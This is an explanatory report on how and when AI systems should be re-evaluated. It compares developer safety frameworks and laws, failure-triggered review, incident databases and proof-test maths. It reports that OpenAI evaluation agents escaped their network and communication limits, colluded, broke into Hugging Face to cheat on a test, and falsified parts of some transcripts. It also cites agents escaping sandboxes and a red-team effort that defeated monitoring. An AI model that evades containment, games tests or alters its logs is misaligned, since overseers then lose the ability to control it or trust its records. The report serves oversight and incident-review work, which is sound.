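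An approval can also depend on competitors. When Google DeepMind decides whether to accept a risk of misuse, it may consider what other public models already allow. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind's release may add little to the danger. That reasoning fails if the rival withdraws its model or improves its safeguards, but Google DeepMind's framework doesn't list either change as a reason to reconsider the approval.

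In the framework, Google DeepMind also promises to periodically assess any model that could get around basic oversight and understands its own situation well enough to significantly undermine human control, but doesn't say how often. It also considers the risks of using these models inside the company. The yearly review described elsewhere in the document applies to the framework itself and doesn't require testing any particular model.

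### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most severe risks, and OpenAI's newer governance framework applies parts of it to meet legal requirements. The *Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI now releases improved models so often that it needs evaluations it can run quickly, along with periodic "deeper dives" to confirm that the quick ones still work. These deeper dives could uncover a latent risk that the quick evaluations miss.

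In its governance framework, OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to elicit a model's abilities as a lower bound on what the model may do in the real world. It also says it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. Both policies protect well against a weak attempt at the time of the original decision, but they don't determine when OpenAI will try again with better methods.

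In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the *Critical* level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the 2025 version of the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI was also dealing with the incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

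OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that for two weeks it had paused *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Some work on Astra met stricter new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. The response was substantial, but many readers would have taken the phrase "halt further development" to mean a simple stop.

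OpenAI is rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new version may require assessments earlier in a model's life. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal and said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

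### The EU Code of Practice

The Code comes closest to covering all five triggers. Under Measure 1.2, a company must run lighter checks, which can be automated, throughout a model's life. It runs them at trigger points it defines, such as dates, amounts of training compute, or stages like opening the model to more users. The company uses the results, along with what it has learned from monitoring and incidents, to decide whether to investigate further or repeat the full assessment.

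OpenAI words this duty more loosely, saying it "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed.

Measure 7.2 requires a company to explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable, in a Model Report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The company must also describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This may be the most useful requirement in any of these texts, because people must write down the triggers for re-evaluation while they still remember what the approval depends on.

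The insurer could have written such a list in January. Its memo assumed that handlers would properly check claims above $2,000, so the list could have required the insurer to look again if the typical check took less than a minute. That condition would have been met by June. The insurer would have been much less likely to list the sentence that repair shops could use to mislead the agent, because it did not know the sentence existed.

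Measure 7.6 requires a company to update its Model Report if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risks. Examples include one of the listed conditions coming true, a serious incident or near miss, and a material change in how people use the model. Changes to the model's capabilities, its *propensities* (what it tends to do) or its *affordances* (what its tools and permissions let it do) can also count.

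In other examples, the company may have to update its report on an unchanged model because researchers have developed much better testing methods or shown that an earlier evaluation was misleading. Before updating the report, the company must repeat the full assessment, though it can reuse the parts that are still valid. If a planned change would require an update, the company must finish this work before releasing the change. Otherwise, it must finish within a reasonable time after learning of the problem.

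These are good triggers for latent risks, but they depend on the company knowing that something is wrong. A developer that hasn't looked for new attacks may have no reason to think its approval is out of date. The Code therefore also requires companies to provide updated reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The six-month deadline has three exemptions. The most important here is that a company doesn't need to send an update if the model hasn't changed since its last report. Unchanged models therefore miss the scheduled review as well as any review triggered by model changes. Suppose a developer leaves a model alone for a year while outsiders learn to get past its refusals. The developer must reassess the model if it finds out about the attacks, but the deadline no longer gives it a reason to look for them. Only the lighter checks and monitoring remain, and the developer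 chooses when to run the checks.

The developer also decides whether a model has changed. The Code's exemption applies only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have all stayed the same. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not materially changed. Read literally, it could cover a model that has gained access to a powerful new tool, although OpenAI also lists riskier uses and integrations as reasons to update a report.

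A company can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month. Testers can then concentrate on the new model, but customers may keep using the old one for years. The six-month rule stops applying to a model that is no longer among the company's most capable, so an insurer that stays with an older, cheaper model could be relying on one that the developer no longer has to review on a schedule. Anthropic's Risk Reports are stronger in this respect because they cover every model that is still publicly deployed.

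The remaining exemption covers models that count as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the company has already assessed. This avoids repeating nearly identical work for each member of a model family. But if the company missed a dangerous ability in the reference model, it may miss the same ability in the related models.

The Code requires an updated report every six months unless an exemption applies, whereas OpenAI promises to "determine whether to update" its report every six months. In practice the two may lead to the same result, since a company following the Code has to decide whether it is exempt. But OpenAI could keep its promise by holding a short meeting and agreeing that nothing material has changed, because the wording doesn't require the decision to be based on any particular evidence.

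### Reporting deadlines

The Code sets much tighter deadlines once a company knows that its model may have been involved in a serious incident.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the initial report under the EU Code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
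| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends further reports at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that. In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which broadly follows California's law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

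Even a 24-hour reporting deadline doesn't shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. Anthropic took about three months to discover what Mythos 5 had done during its April evaluation, and such a deadline would have started only then. OpenAI's governance framework lists several ways the company may learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employee reports, user complaints, and the press. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more safety incidents and was introducing a new process for reporting such problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

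Reporting an incident is also different from re-evaluating the model. The Code treats serious incidents as a possible reason to update the Model Report. California's law requires a report to the authorities but doesn't specify a new test. OpenAI says it investigates the cause of each incident and "may also conduct a retrospective if needed". An investigator can find and fix the cause of one failure without checking whether the rest of the case for approving the model still holds.

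### What the laws make binding

The California law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its stricter duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and follow it. They can be fined for breaking their own published rules, so a voluntary promise can become a legal duty once it is in the framework.

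This gives companies a reason to choose their words carefully, and may explain why some now keep separate documents. OpenAI uses its governance framework to meet the law's basic requirements and describes its more ambitious practices in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. An outsider who wants to know when a company *must* re-evaluate a model should therefore start with the document written to comply with the law.

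The law also lets developers define what counts as a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. A company must publish a new transparency report when it releases such a version, and its framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. This lets companies adapt the rule to different kinds of models, but two companies could make the same change and reach different conclusions about whether they must publish a new report.

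The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show that it meets those duties in some other way.

Most of these duties still leave developers to judge themselves, a weakness Williams and Freund identified in Anthropic's policy. Outside auditors with access to the test results could check a developer's finding that a model has not materially changed, or ask how old the evidence in a new risk report is.

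## What goes unseen when only failures trigger a review?

The policies and laws described so far mostly bind a few large developers. Other organisations that run AI systems often have a simpler option, which is to investigate only after a system fails. This approach requires no work while all goes well, and each review addresses a problem that really happened. But a review can start only after someone who can order it hears about the failure.

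### From a fault to a review

A fault usually has to harm someone before people look for it. Somebody must then notice the harm, suspect that the AI system caused it, and report it to a person who can act. That person must recognise that several reports describe the same problem. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for public databases of AI incidents and points out that biases at different stages multiply.

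The table tracks three faults in the claims agent: the wrongful refusals that follow the court ruling on water damage, the duplicate payments, and a new fault, unreadable letters sent to some claimants. The percentages are assumptions. The insurer receives too many mistaken complaints to investigate each one, so it reviews the agent only if three people report the same problem in one month.

| Each month | Unreadable letters | Wrongful refusals | Duplicate payments |
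|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with harm | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Someone notices a mistake | 57 (95%) | 12 (20%) | 0.8 (2%) |
| They suspect the agent | 51 (90%) | 3 (25%) | 0.4 (50%) |
| They report it to someone who can act | 26 (50%) | 1 (33%) | 0.2 (50%) |
| Average wait for three reports in a month | 4 days | 1 year | 70 years |

If independent reports arrive at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of at least three in a given month is 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ + λ²/2). For the wrongful refusals, λ is 1 and the chance is 8%, so the insurer would typically refuse about 750 valid claims before investigating. For the duplicate payments, the chance is about 0.1%.

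Small changes could shorten the wait considerably. If the insurer stated in every refusal letter that an AI system had made the decision, perhaps half of the people who noticed a mistake would suspect the system, instead of a quarter. That would double λ to 2 and cut the average wait from a year to three months. The insurer could also act on a single report, which would cut the wait to about seven weeks, but it would have to investigate every mistaken complaint.

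### How often users notice

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024. A newer AI model, used to label the conversations, identified some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of these failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. Another 12% were clearly visible from the user's reaction, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

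"Invisible" failures here can include ones the user noticed, because someone who spots a bad answer and closes the window leaves no sign of it. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. In longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. An operator who waits for complaints learns nothing, whether the user missed the error or noticed it and left.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old questions to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. This second finding is weak evidence about today's users, because no users replied to the new answers.

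Whether a failure is visible also depends on the user's skill. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports that 85.6% of failures were invisible among the least fluent users, compared with 22.1% among the most fluent. The fluent users had more failures overall, and more of them were visible, partly because these users pushed back when an answer was wrong. An operator could therefore see complaints rise only because its users were getting better at using the system. Most people who use the claims agent do so once every few years and see only one decision, so they can't easily notice that it is treating a whole group of claims wrongly.

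### Three bugs in Claude

In August 2025, many users of Anthropic's Claude models noticed that something was wrong, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what the investigation found, which was three separate bugs in the software that ran the models.

The first bug began on August 5. Anthropic was preparing servers that could handle much longer inputs, and its routing software mistakenly sent some ordinary requests for the model Sonnet 4 to these servers, which gave worse answers. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

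The problem affected some users more than others, which these averages don't show. Once a request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. Others saw nothing unusual, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

The second bug came from a faulty configuration on August 25. It occasionally made the models choose words or characters that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

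The third bug was hidden for months. A language model writes text by assigning a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and other software then picks one. Anthropic used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens quickly, and in some conditions it returned completely wrong results. A workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide this. In late August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and the bug appeared in the model Haiku 3.5. Whether it occurred depended on unrelated details, such as which operations had run before it or whether a debugging tool was on.

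Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and *canary releases*, in which a change goes to a small group of users first. It says its evaluations didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy tests.

The early fault would have been hard to measure, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally passed 80% of the tasks in a test, and misrouting lowered its chance of passing a task by 20 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall score would fall by 0.16 points. Testers would need about 250,000 tasks for a fall of that size to be twice the standard error. If 16% of requests were misrouted, they would need about 625. A test that bypassed the routing software used for customers' requests wouldn't have shown the fault, whatever share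 of requests was misrouted.

Canary releases have a similar weakness. At the initial rate, only about eight of 1,000 requests from a canary group would have gone to the wrong servers. A canary release on August 5 also could not have tested what would happen when engineers changed the distribution of work 24 days later.

Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit when Anthropic's engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback. This protects users, but it often kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. The company knew that complaints were increasing, but it had no clear way to connect them to particular changes. When complaints spiked on August 29, nobody immediately linked them to the routine change made that day.

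Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms on September 16. It reversed the other two changes between September 2 and September 12, the last of them after users reported problems with Opus 3. It then developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters, replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact method, and said it would build tools for investigating feedback that preserve users' privacy.

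Users found a problem that the company's tests had missed, which is a success for failure-triggered review. But this was an easy case in some respects, because Claude had millions of users, many were programmers who could see that their code was worse, and they talked to each other online. Even so, the first fix came 28 days after the first bug. An insurer with 60 affected claimants a month, who have never met, would find a similar problem much harder to detect.

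### Early signs at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face arose from an OpenAI evaluation rather than from customer use. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards, and the agents were meant to have no access to the internet or to one another. They got around both restrictions, worked together, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, mostly to try to cheat on the test.

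According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team observed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On July 4 the agents' activity caused a shared service to fail. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed a known hole and rebuilt the service, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. The evaluations resumed, and the agents found new ways out.

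Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. It could tell that an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI received a security alert about its own network on July 19 and connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day. By then, about eight weeks after the first observations, people had noticed and recorded harm, but nobody had recognised the pattern.

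OpenAI then looked beyond the security holes and reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible. It found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced this behaviour. It also re-examined the test, whose 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the break-in. Some of them may have been impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

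In another test, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt. That is reassuring for customers, but the same model can be much more dangerous in a setting that the case for approving it for customers doesn't cover.

Before July, OpenAI used software to monitor the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and most of its internal programming work, but not in these evaluations. When it later ran its current monitoring system on the agents' activity, it concluded that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, since OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

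OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In the most serious cases, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It has also set clearer rules for who must respond to an alarm and who can approve a restart. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models.

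The incident was not the only cause of these changes. The separate finding about Astra's cyber abilities also led to stricter monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that finding came from internal evaluations, and Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers July 7 to 13. It does not cover the earlier problems in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the quality of OpenAI's response. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, which was too much to read,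 so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though always on a small scale. This complicates any review that starts with a failure, because investigators usually begin with the logs. A model that can alter its logs may hide the fault and weaken the evidence of its cause. In October, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record AI systems' behaviour as critical security infrastructure. The same month, it reported that a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents had uncovered several new weaknesses without the need for another incident.

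### What incident databases leave out

An operator can also learn from other operators' failures. Several public databases collect reports of harm from AI systems. If they were reasonably complete, an operator with no incidents of its own could watch them for problems in similar systems.

Incident databases are far from complete. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD's monitor, which uses software to sort news reports, held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm). The counts differ mostly because the two databases use different methods. The OECD monitor processes the news in four-day windows, so it can count one event several times if journalists return to it later.

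Both rely mostly on the press, which is more likely to report sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers who can make themselves heard. Mengesha and colleagues contrast a chatbot that shocks the public with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody sues, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

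*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and that most of the incidents involved systems by American companies. If those seven don't read Portuguese newspapers, an operator in Brazil who searches the database and finds nothing has little evidence that similar systems haven't failed.

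In their main case study, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that when users in the United States sought support, chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. After removing duplicates and general news stories, they found one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025 in the OECD monitor. The counts are not fully comparable, because the monitor's cases involved physical harm and most of the estimated conversations probably did not. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the monitor contains only a tiny fraction of these failures.

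The trend is just as easy to misread. Conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60% to about a third. The number of harmful responses rose even though the chatbots became safer per conversation. An operator who used the number of incidents as a trigger would re-evaluate the system because its use had grown.

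Companies' own reporting leaves out many AI risks, even after an incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. For 1,901 incidents, the companies involved had filed reports both before and after. In half of these, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next report. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Their filings covered the type of risk in 67% of cases where a system malfunctioned or came under attack, but in only 2% of cases of harm to society, such as damage to the flow of reliable information.

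Securities filings exist to inform investors, so they can't be expected to list every accident. Still, the pattern fits a remark by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited by the think tank CNAS (2026), that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents they contain. OpenAI might have said much less about its agents if they had never left its network.

### Would reporting near misses help?

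Aviation reviews near misses as well as crashes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and a pilot who reports an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that aviation explicitly inspired the AI Incident Database. The database also accepts near misses, but newspapers seldom report them.

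Reviewing near misses would be valuable because they usually outnumber accidents, and an operator can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. If the claims agent tries to pay $9,000 without approval and the payment tool blocks it, nobody loses anything, but the insurer learns that only one safeguard prevented the payment. The payment tool can record every blocked attempt automatically, so the insurer doesn't need to rely on honest reporting, as it would with a pilot.

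But this works only where a safeguard records the attempt. No part of the claims agent checks for duplicate payments, so a duplicate is paid and never becomes a near miss. Pilots are also trained to recognise a close call and have an obvious interest in preventing the next one, whereas a claimant who receives a wrongly worded refusal letter may not know anything happened.

AI incidents also suggest that collecting near misses isn't enough. In May 2026, METR published a report based partly on internal information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from the closed environments meant to contain them. METR (2026) rates such incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded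 its instructions and what it did to avoid detection. OpenAI therefore had warnings from across the industry, and soon afterwards from its own staff, well before the break-in at Hugging Face.

No rule seems to have obliged anyone to act on them. After the break-in, METR called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. It wants these researchers to be able to run the models and examine training data to find out why a model misbehaved. The company still decides whether to give them access. Two legal experts quoted by Common Dreams, a news site, point out that everyone known to have examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They propose a federal body that could compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony.

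A confidential system for near misses would probably help most with the last two steps, reporting and recognising patterns, because an analyst who sees reports from twenty companies can spot a problem that each has seen only once. The evidence comes mainly from other industries, and it's unclear how much of the benefit would carry over to AI.

### Which risks can wait for a failure

Waiting for a failure is reasonable when the harm that accumulates before the review is small and the operator can undo it. The unreadable letters meet both conditions because the insurer would send about seven before the third complaint and could then send them again. Running a monthly evaluation just to catch such letters four days sooner would be wasteful.

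The wrongful refusals can be only partly put right. The insurer can reopen 750 claims and pay them with interest, but some claimants will have lived with a damaged kitchen for a year, and others will have moved or died. The harm also spreads when an error takes longer to surface. If the agent underpays for drying out a flooded wall, the owner may not find mould until two winters later, and by then the agent will have handled hundreds of similar claims the same way.

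When harm is spread across many people, no one may ever complain. If the agent undervalues 1,000 older cars a month by $200 each, customers lose $200,000 a month, more than twice what the duplicate payments could cost the insurer. But a customer who receives $3,800 for a car worth $4,000 is unlikely to hire a lawyer, and the figure will match what neighbours received.

If a system leaks every customer's file, a review afterwards can prevent a second leak but can't undo the first. Agents make this problem more common because they take actions as well as giving advice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that an agent may hand control back only after it has started or finished something consequential, leaving the user little or no time to intervene. If the claims agent wrongly advises a handler to pay a fraudster, the handler can still refuse, but if the agent sends the money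 itself, the insurer has to try to get it back.

People who hide their actions are also unlikely to set off a failure-triggered review. The repair shops that discovered the useful sentence for their invoices have good reason to keep their claims looking normal. Mengesha and colleagues had a related problem with deliberate harm. They couldn't classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't announce themselves and their failed attempts go unreported.

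### Evidence from real use

Defenders of failure-triggered review can argue that incidents are the only evidence from real use. Evaluations cover only the situations that testers thought of, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. An incident shows that a particular failure can happen with real users and the full system in place. Anthropic's bugs support this argument, since its users noticed a decline that its evaluations had missed. The company concluded that it needs continuous feedback from users in addition to tests.

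This is a good reason to investigate incidents thoroughly, but incidents are only one kind of evidence from real use. An operator can also carefully check a random sample of cases, whether or not anyone complained. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems when harms are too private or diffuse for people to report. Their own estimate for self-harm depended on OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

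The insurer could do this cheaply. Suppose the agent refuses 2,000 claims a month and 60 of those refusals (3%) are wrong because of the court ruling. A claims lawyer who knew about the ruling and read 100 randomly chosen refusals would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones. At half an hour each, the review would take 50 hours, whereas the insurer would wait a year on average to receive three complaints.

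## How often should a scheduled review take place, and what will it miss?

A claims lawyer will read 100 refusals only if somebody asks her to, and when there are no complaints, that request usually has to be scheduled. Maintenance engineers have long used scheduled reviews to find faults that normal operation doesn't reveal, and they have worked out how the interval between reviews affects how long those faults last.

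### Checking whether something still works

In *reliability-centred maintenance*, a method that grew out of the airline industry, a *hidden failure* is one that the people running the equipment wouldn't notice in normal use. When a factory's main pump breaks, production stops and everyone knows, but a broken smoke detector has no effect until there is a fire. A hidden failure does no harm alone, but it removes the protection against the next failure.

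Engineers look for hidden failures with *failure-finding tasks*. Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding* (1998) stresses that these tasks check whether a device works, not whether it looks all right. To test a fire alarm, for example, someone blows smoke at the detector and listens for the bell. Up to 40% of the ways a modern industrial system can fail may be hidden, though this figure comes from one practitioner's experience, not a survey.

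AI systems have protective devices too, including content filters, spending limits and human reviewers. If a software update removes the claims agent's $2,000 payment limit, the loss has no effect until the agent tries to pay more than that without approval. The insurer could test the limit every week by submitting a fictitious $9,000 claim and seeing whether the agent pays it without approval.

### How long a fault lasts

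IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic and programmable systems, calls a periodic check for hidden failures a *proof test*. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, explains that these tests have to be repeated because the longer a safety device goes untested, the more likely it is that a dangerous fault has developed unseen.

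Suppose faults arise at random at a rate of r a year, and a test every T years finds and fixes all of them. If rT is small, the chance that a fault arises between two tests is about rT. It is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for half of it. The system is therefore faulty and undetected for about rT/2 of the time. With one fault every two years and a test every six months, that is 12.5% of the time, or six and a half weeks a year. (The exact figure is 11.5%, and the approximation gets worse as rT grows.)

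A fault in a safety device matters only if something calls on the device before the next test. For example, a filter might stop the claims agent from sending one customer's file to another. Suppose the filter breaks once every two years on average, and the agent tries to send a wrong file once every five years. With tests every six months, the filter is broken about 12.5% of the time, so the chance of a leak is about 0.2 × 12.5%, or 2.5% a year. To keep it below 1%, the insurer has to test the filter more often than every 2.4 months.

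This works only if tests are much more frequent than the events they prepare for. If the agent tried to send a wrong file every month, customers would usually discover the broken filter before the testers did. The agent's ordinary decisions are an extreme case because it makes 20,000 a month. When it starts to refuse valid claims, the harm begins at once, and a review can only limit how long it lasts.

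### Reviews that miss the fault

If reviews can miss faults, the mean detection delay also depends on the probability s that a review finds a given fault, which is assumed here to be independent of earlier reviews. With an interval T between reviews, the first review after the fault begins comes T/2 later on average. Finding the fault takes 1/s reviews on average, which adds 1/s − 1 intervals. The mean detection delay is therefore T/2 + T(1/s − 1), which simplifies to T(1/s − 1/2). For six-monthly reviews, this is nine months if s = 0.5 and 27 months if s = 0.2.

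An operator can shorten the delay by reviewing more often or by catching more faults in each review. In the nine-month case, doubling the number of reviews would cut the delay to 4.5 months, and catching every fault would cut it to three. In this formula, doubling the share of faults each review catches (s) always helps slightly more than halving the time between reviews (T). Anthropic made this kind of trade in 2024, when it lengthened its interval from three months to six to allow more thorough tests. If a rushed quarterly review finds 30% of faults, the delay is 8.5 months, and a six-monthly review has to find at least 52% to do as well.

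The formula depends heavily on the assumption that each review detects faults independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, give two meanings for a test's *coverage*. It can be the chance of detecting a fault that is present, which is what s means above, or the share of faults that the test is able to reveal. After two years of six-monthly reviews with 50% coverage in the first sense, only about 6% of the faults present at the start remain. In the second sense, half of them remain, and they will still be there after twenty years. The answers in the insurer's January test predate the court ruling on water damage, so the insurer will mark the wrongful refusals as correct every time it repeats the test.

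HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* shows how much the untested part can matter. A valve that should close in an emergency develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.016 a year, and the plant can test it fully only during a shutdown every four years. By the rT/2 formula, the valve is out of action 3.2% of the time. Moving the valve slightly every three months, without closing it, reveals some of the faults and cuts the figure to 1.5%. Even hourly movements would not cut it below 1.4%, because they can't reveal the other faults.

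The insurer's weekly test of the payment limit has the same weakness. It is easy to run and worth doing, but fifty successful tests a year provide no evidence about how the agent values older cars.

Reliability engineers often assume for simplicity that proof tests are perfect. In *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) call this assumption too optimistic for many applications, since creating the emergency that a device is meant to handle is often impractical or dangerous. Rausand and Lundteigen explain that a perfect test takes place under the same conditions as a real emergency, reveals every hidden fault without causing new ones, and leads to repairs that leave the equipment as good as new.

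AI developers have had trouble with all of this. Models can recognise tests, OpenAI's evaluation led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround too early.

### The cheapest interval

More frequent reviews shorten faults but cost more. Let c be the cost of a review and h the harm that an undetected fault does per year. Reviews cost c/T a year. If they find every fault, the expected harm is h × rT/2 a year. The total, c/T + rhT/2, is lowest when its derivative, −c/T² + rh/2, is zero, which gives an interval of

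T = √(2c/(rh)).

Suppose a full review of the claims agent costs $50,000, a new fault arises every two years (r = 0.5), and an undetected fault costs the insurer and its customers $2 million a year, a little less than the undervalued cars cost customers. The cheapest interval between reviews is then √0.1 years, or about 3.8 months.

| Interval | Reviews, per year | Expected harm, per year | Total |
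|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $600,000 | $42,000 | $642,000 |
| 2 months | $300,000 | $83,000 | $383,000 |
| 3.8 months | $158,000 | $158,000 | $316,000 |
| 6 months | $100,000 | $250,000 | $350,000 |
| 12 months | $50,000 | $500,000 | $550,000 |

The total changes little near the minimum. Reviewing every six months raises it by only about 11% over the best interval, so the insurer needn't worry about choosing between four months and five. An interval half or twice the best one raises the total by 25%, and one that is ten times too short or too long makes it about five times as high.

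If reviews miss some faults, the cheapest interval may be shorter or longer, depending on why they miss them. If each review has an independent 50% chance of finding any fault, the expected harm becomes rhT(1/s − 1/2) and the cheapest interval falls to 2.2 months, because it is worth paying for another chance to find what the last review missed. But if the reviews can never find half of the faults, frequent reviews help only with the other half, so the value of r that matters is 0.25 and the cheapest interval rises to 5.4 months. An insurer that knows only that its reviews "catch about half" can't tell which case applies. In the second case, it should spend the money on a different test.

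Engineers use far more elaborate methods than this formula, but these may not help much in simple cases. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) reports that earlier studies found two simple rules cost about the same as an optimal plan for a single component: inspecting at regular intervals, and inspecting whenever the estimated probability of failure passes a fixed threshold.

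However, an AI agent has many components that change at different speeds, so it may help to vary the interval between reviews. *Dynamic Inspection Planning for Systems with Individually Repairable Components* (2019) proposes recalculating the next interval from the current age of every part, to minimise the combined cost of inspections, replacements and downtime. The insurer's reviewers could similarly choose the next date at the end of each review. They might return in two months if the host had just moved to a new model, or in six if little had changed and they had found no problems.

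### Guessing r and h for an AI system

A chemical plant can look up how often a type of valve sticks, because thousands of similar valves have been in use for years. The insurer has only one agent, and any fault rate it measured last year partly reflects a model and harness it no longer uses.

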